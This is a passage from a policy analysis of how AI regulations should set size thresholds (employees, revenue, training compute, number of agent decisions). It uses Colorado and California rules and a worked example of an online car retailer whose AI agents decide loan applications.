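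Legislators often lack the numbers for this comparison. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) complains that Colorado published no quantitative estimate of what its rules would cost. He wants one, and either at least 12 months to comply or a phased introduction of the duties. The Chamber has an interest in delay, but the request for an estimate is fair. Legislators would have an equal need for an estimate of the harm prevented, since they can't tell from costs alone whether an exemption is justified.

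#### Harm from exempt firms

Exempting a firm also affects its competitors. Kaplow (2019) points out in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* that exempt firms may cause a disproportionate share of the harm, partly because the exemption draws harmful business to them. A lender that doesn't have to review its refusals can charge slightly less and take customers from one that does.

Kaplow also finds that firms' incentive to shrink below a threshold can be too weak as well as too strong. A factory that cuts its output to become exempt may pollute more per unit but produce fewer units, so society can gain from the cut. This possible benefit disappears if the threshold counts employees and the firm replaces them with AI agents, because the firm becomes exempt while producing as much as before.

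### Matching the measure to the purpose

If a duty does need a size test, its purpose should determine the measure:

| Purpose of the measure | Suitable measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Find duties owed to staff | Headcount | A staff committee |
| Judge whether a firm can pay | Revenue, or revenue minus the cost of goods resold | A yearly outside audit |
| Find developers of powerful models | Training compute, as a first filter | Safety tests before release |
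| Find agents that can harm people | What the agents may do, then how many decisions they make | Human review of a refused loan |

Duties owed to staff may need two of these measures. A committee for three employees would make little sense, so a minimum headcount is reasonable. But if legislators set a higher minimum only because they thought small employers couldn't afford the duty, they should also cover smaller employers with enough revenue to afford it. For example, a duty could cover firms with at least 50 employees, as well as firms with at least 15 employees and €20 million in revenue. An accounting firm that used agents to shrink from 70 employees to 45 would still owe the duty if its revenue stayed at or above €20 million.

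The amending bill in Colorado would have exempted some small developers based partly on the number of decisions made with their systems. To qualify, a developer had to be young, with little revenue and investment, and deployers could use its systems for at most 10,000 important decisions a year. That cap would have fallen to 5,000 and then 2,500. California's rules on automated decisions already use a related measure and set no employee threshold. They cover businesses that meet any one of three tests (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*): handling the personal data of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, having revenue of about $28 million, or earning more than half of revenue from selling or sharing personal data.

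A threshold based on decisions must define which ones count. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, warned Colorado that a broad reading could require notices about shift assignments and schedule changes, leaving firms with fewer resources for people who had lost a job or been refused one. The concern is reasonable, but the act already addresses much of it by excluding routine scheduling, customer service triage and other low-stakes decisions. The threshold should use the same exclusions so that a firm doesn't cross it through routine work such as scheduling deliveries.

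### Drafting tools and their side effects

Replacing AND with OR is the simplest way to keep high-revenue firms under a duty when they cut staff. It also covers more firms that may struggle to pay, such as the commodity trader with a 1% margin. Subtracting the cost of goods resold from revenue largely solves this, because the trader would then count as a €20 million business.

#### Making it easier to cross a threshold

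Duties can rise gradually with size. In the earlier example, $20,000 of yearly duties began with the fiftieth employee, so a firm whose extra workers each added $5,000 to profit might make more by stopping at 49. If the duties instead cost $2,000 more for each employee from the fiftieth to the fifty-ninth, each of those hires would still add $3,000 to profit, and the firm would have no reason to stop at 49. This works well for payments or weeks of leave, but not for duties that can't be divided, such as setting up a staff committee. It also doesn't help employees of a firm that shrinks to save money.

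The amending bill in Colorado would have phased in its size limits by date instead of by firm size. A deployer with 120 FTE would have stayed exempt until April 2029, giving it time to prepare, but also time to replace 21 people with agents and fall below 100. The wording also left a gap. The first period ended "before March 31, 2028" and the second began on April 1, so no limit would have applied on March 31, and the same gap recurred a year later.

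An average over several years prevents a firm from losing or gaining an exemption because of one unusual month. Under the amending bill, a deployer had to stay below the limit at all times while it used the system, so a few seasonal workers could have ended its exemption. But an average reacts slowly to fast growth. If an AI-run firm's turnover goes from €50 million to €200 million to €600 million, its three-year average is €283 million, so a threshold of €450 million does not yet cover it. A drafter can use the latest year to decide when a duty starts and the average to decide when it ends.

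France's five-year delay softens the jump in obligations at 50 employees, but one year below the threshold restarts the clock. A firm could therefore have 55 employees for four years, drop to 49 for the fifth, and repeat this indefinitely. AI agents would make that easier, since the firm could rent six of them for a year instead of turning away work. Restarting the clock only after two or three years below the threshold would make this strategy much less attractive.

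#### Keeping firms covered when they shrink

A law can keep a duty in force for some time after headcount falls. A five-year extension would preserve the right to family leave for the accounting firm's 45 remaining employees. The law could end the extension early if revenue falls as sharply as headcount, to avoid burdening a failing firm.

But the extension makes crossing the threshold riskier. If the duties cost $20,000 a year, a firm that hires a fiftieth employee and lets someone go a year later would pay $100,000 over the following five years. Some firms would never hire a fiftieth employee, so bunching could increase. The extension also favors new competitors that have always had 45 employees. An owner could try to escape it by moving the business to a new company, so the law would need to treat that company as a continuation of the old one.

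#### Updating the numbers

Legislators can index a revenue threshold to inflation. An employee threshold would need a different index, such as revenue per employee. If revenue per employee doubled, a threshold of 50 would fall to 25. But a national index would also lower the threshold for bakeries, which might need as many people as before. Separate indexes for each industry would give firms a reason to dispute which industry they belong to. In most cases, adding a revenue test is simpler.

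A review date helps only if someone has to act on it. A law could require the regulator to propose new thresholds when the covered firms' share of an industry's revenue falls by ten percentage points. Setting the whole rule to expire would put more pressure on legislators, but the people it protects would lose those protections if the legislature didn't renew it in time.

### One firm, four tests

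Suppose an online retailer has 40 employees and sells 30,000 used cars a year for €20,000 each, so its turnover is €600 million. It runs 3,000 AI agents on rented models and has never trained a model. The agents buy and price the cars, answer questions and arrange deliveries. They also decide 100,000 car loan applications a year and refuse 40,000 of them.

A legislator wants firms like this one to explain refusals and offer human review. If one in ten rejected applicants asks for a review and each review takes half an hour, the retailer needs 2,000 hours of work a year. That is a little more than one full-time job, or about €75,000. Whether it owes the duty depends on the test:

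| Test | The retailer's number | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50 employees | 40 | No |
| At least €50 million in turnover | €600 million | Yes |
| More than 10^25 operations of training compute | None | No |
| At least 10,000 loan decisions a year by AI agents | 100,000 | Yes |

#### How the retailer responds

**Headcount.** The retailer is already exempt from the duty and can hire nine more people before it applies. If the legislator lowers the threshold to 30, the retailer can still avoid the duty by replacing 11 employees with agents. Since the duty costs €75,000, this saves money if replacing each employee adds less than about €6,800 a year in costs. The lower threshold could therefore lead to 11 people losing their jobs without helping any loan applicants.

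**Revenue.** The retailer can stop buying cars and instead sell them for their owners at a commission of 8%, or €1,600 per car. Its turnover then falls to €48 million, just below the threshold. Saving €75,000 would hardly justify rewriting 30,000 contracts a year, but the switch might be worthwhile if several expensive duties began at €50 million. Instead of turnover, a legislator can count the total value of sales, which is still €600 million, or turnover minus the cost of cars bought for resale. If the retailer used to buy each car for €18,400, the second measure gives €48 million under either kind of contract, so switching to commission gains nothing.

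A threshold based on training compute would give the retailer nothing to avoid. Even if the law counted the original developer's training compute toward the total of any firm that fine-tunes a model, the retailer could use the model without fine-tuning it.

**Decisions by agents.** The retailer has more ways to respond to this test:

- It can have an employee confirm every refusal, and then claim that a person made the decision. With 250 working days a year, that is 160 refusals a day, or three minutes each for one employee.
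- It can divide the applications among 11 companies so that each decides fewer than 10,000. Counting companies with the same owner together prevents this.
- It can send the applications to a bank. If the test also covers the bank, the applicants lose nothing.
- It can have an agent recommend paying in cash to shoppers whom it expects to refuse. They never apply, so the retailer records no refusal.

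California and Colorado differ in how they treat the employee who confirms refusals. California's rules apply only if a business decides without human involvement. To count as involved, the reviewer must understand the output, analyze it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The retailer could try to argue that three minutes is enough time to do this. Colorado covers any output that affects the outcome and is more than a minor factor. According to Crenshaw, the state's October draft presumes that the output had this much influence if the reviewer saw it and the decision agrees with it.

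Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, because a reviewer can reach the same conclusion independently. The draft accounts for this possibility by letting a firm rebut the presumption if it shows that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. It makes sense to put the burden on the firm because the firm, unlike an applicant, has the records needed to prove this.

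Shoppers who never apply for credit are harder to protect. Colorado's act excludes product recommendations from its definition of an important decision, and the retailer could claim that advice to pay in cash is a product recommendation. A drafter could close this gap by limiting the exclusion to recommendations that don't steer people away from credit, housing or another covered service.

If the law required a person to spend half an hour on every refusal, not just those that applicants contest, the retailer would need 20,000 hours of work a year. At 1,600 hours per job, it would have to hire 12 or 13 people, which would bring it above 50 employees and give its staff the protections that start there. But the duty would cost about €750,000 a year, and most of those hours would go to refusals that nobody had contested.

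For this retailer, the best choice is a test based on loan decisions, with revenue as an alternative for duties that require spending money. Its employees need a separate rule with a lower headcount threshold or a revenue test, because a right to human review for loan applicants does not help a worker who needs family leave.

### Records that show whether the rule is failing

A regulator that hears only from covered firms can't see what happens to those that leave. It needs a short yearly return from exempt firms too, at least from those with substantial revenue or many decisions. Tax and payroll records can supply some of the figures:

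| Record | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Headcount from payroll records, and revenue | Covered firms' share of revenue falls, or many firms leave the duty without losing sales |
| Turnover and the total value of sales arranged | Turnover drops but the value of sales does not |
| Number of decisions and refusals | Many firms report slightly fewer decisions than the threshold |
| Reviews requested, time spent and decisions changed | Reviewers take a few minutes and almost never change a decision |
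| Complaints about covered and exempt firms | A growing share concerns exempt firms |

A low rate of changed decisions could also mean that the agents decide well. To tell the difference, the regulator can have independent reviewers examine a random sample of refusals. If the independent reviewers would change 15% of the decisions and the firm's own reviewers change 1%, the firm's reviews are probably a formality.

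Colorado's act requires only some of this information. Deployers must keep records showing they comply, but they don't have to file them regularly. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many enforcement actions the office brought against developers and deployers, and how often it first gave them time to fix a violation. The report doesn't have to give the firms' sizes, and the reporting requirement ends on January 1, 2030, so legislators are guaranteed only two reports.

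The first reports may also contain little. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported in October that enforcement was suspended because of a lawsuit by the AI company xAI. The suspension also covers the replacement act and lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Even without the lawsuit, the attorney general's department would have little staff time for enforcement. The act gives it only $46,190 for the first fiscal year, on the assumption that the work requires 0.4 of a full-time position. A low number of enforcement actions would therefore be very weak evidence of how many firms comply.
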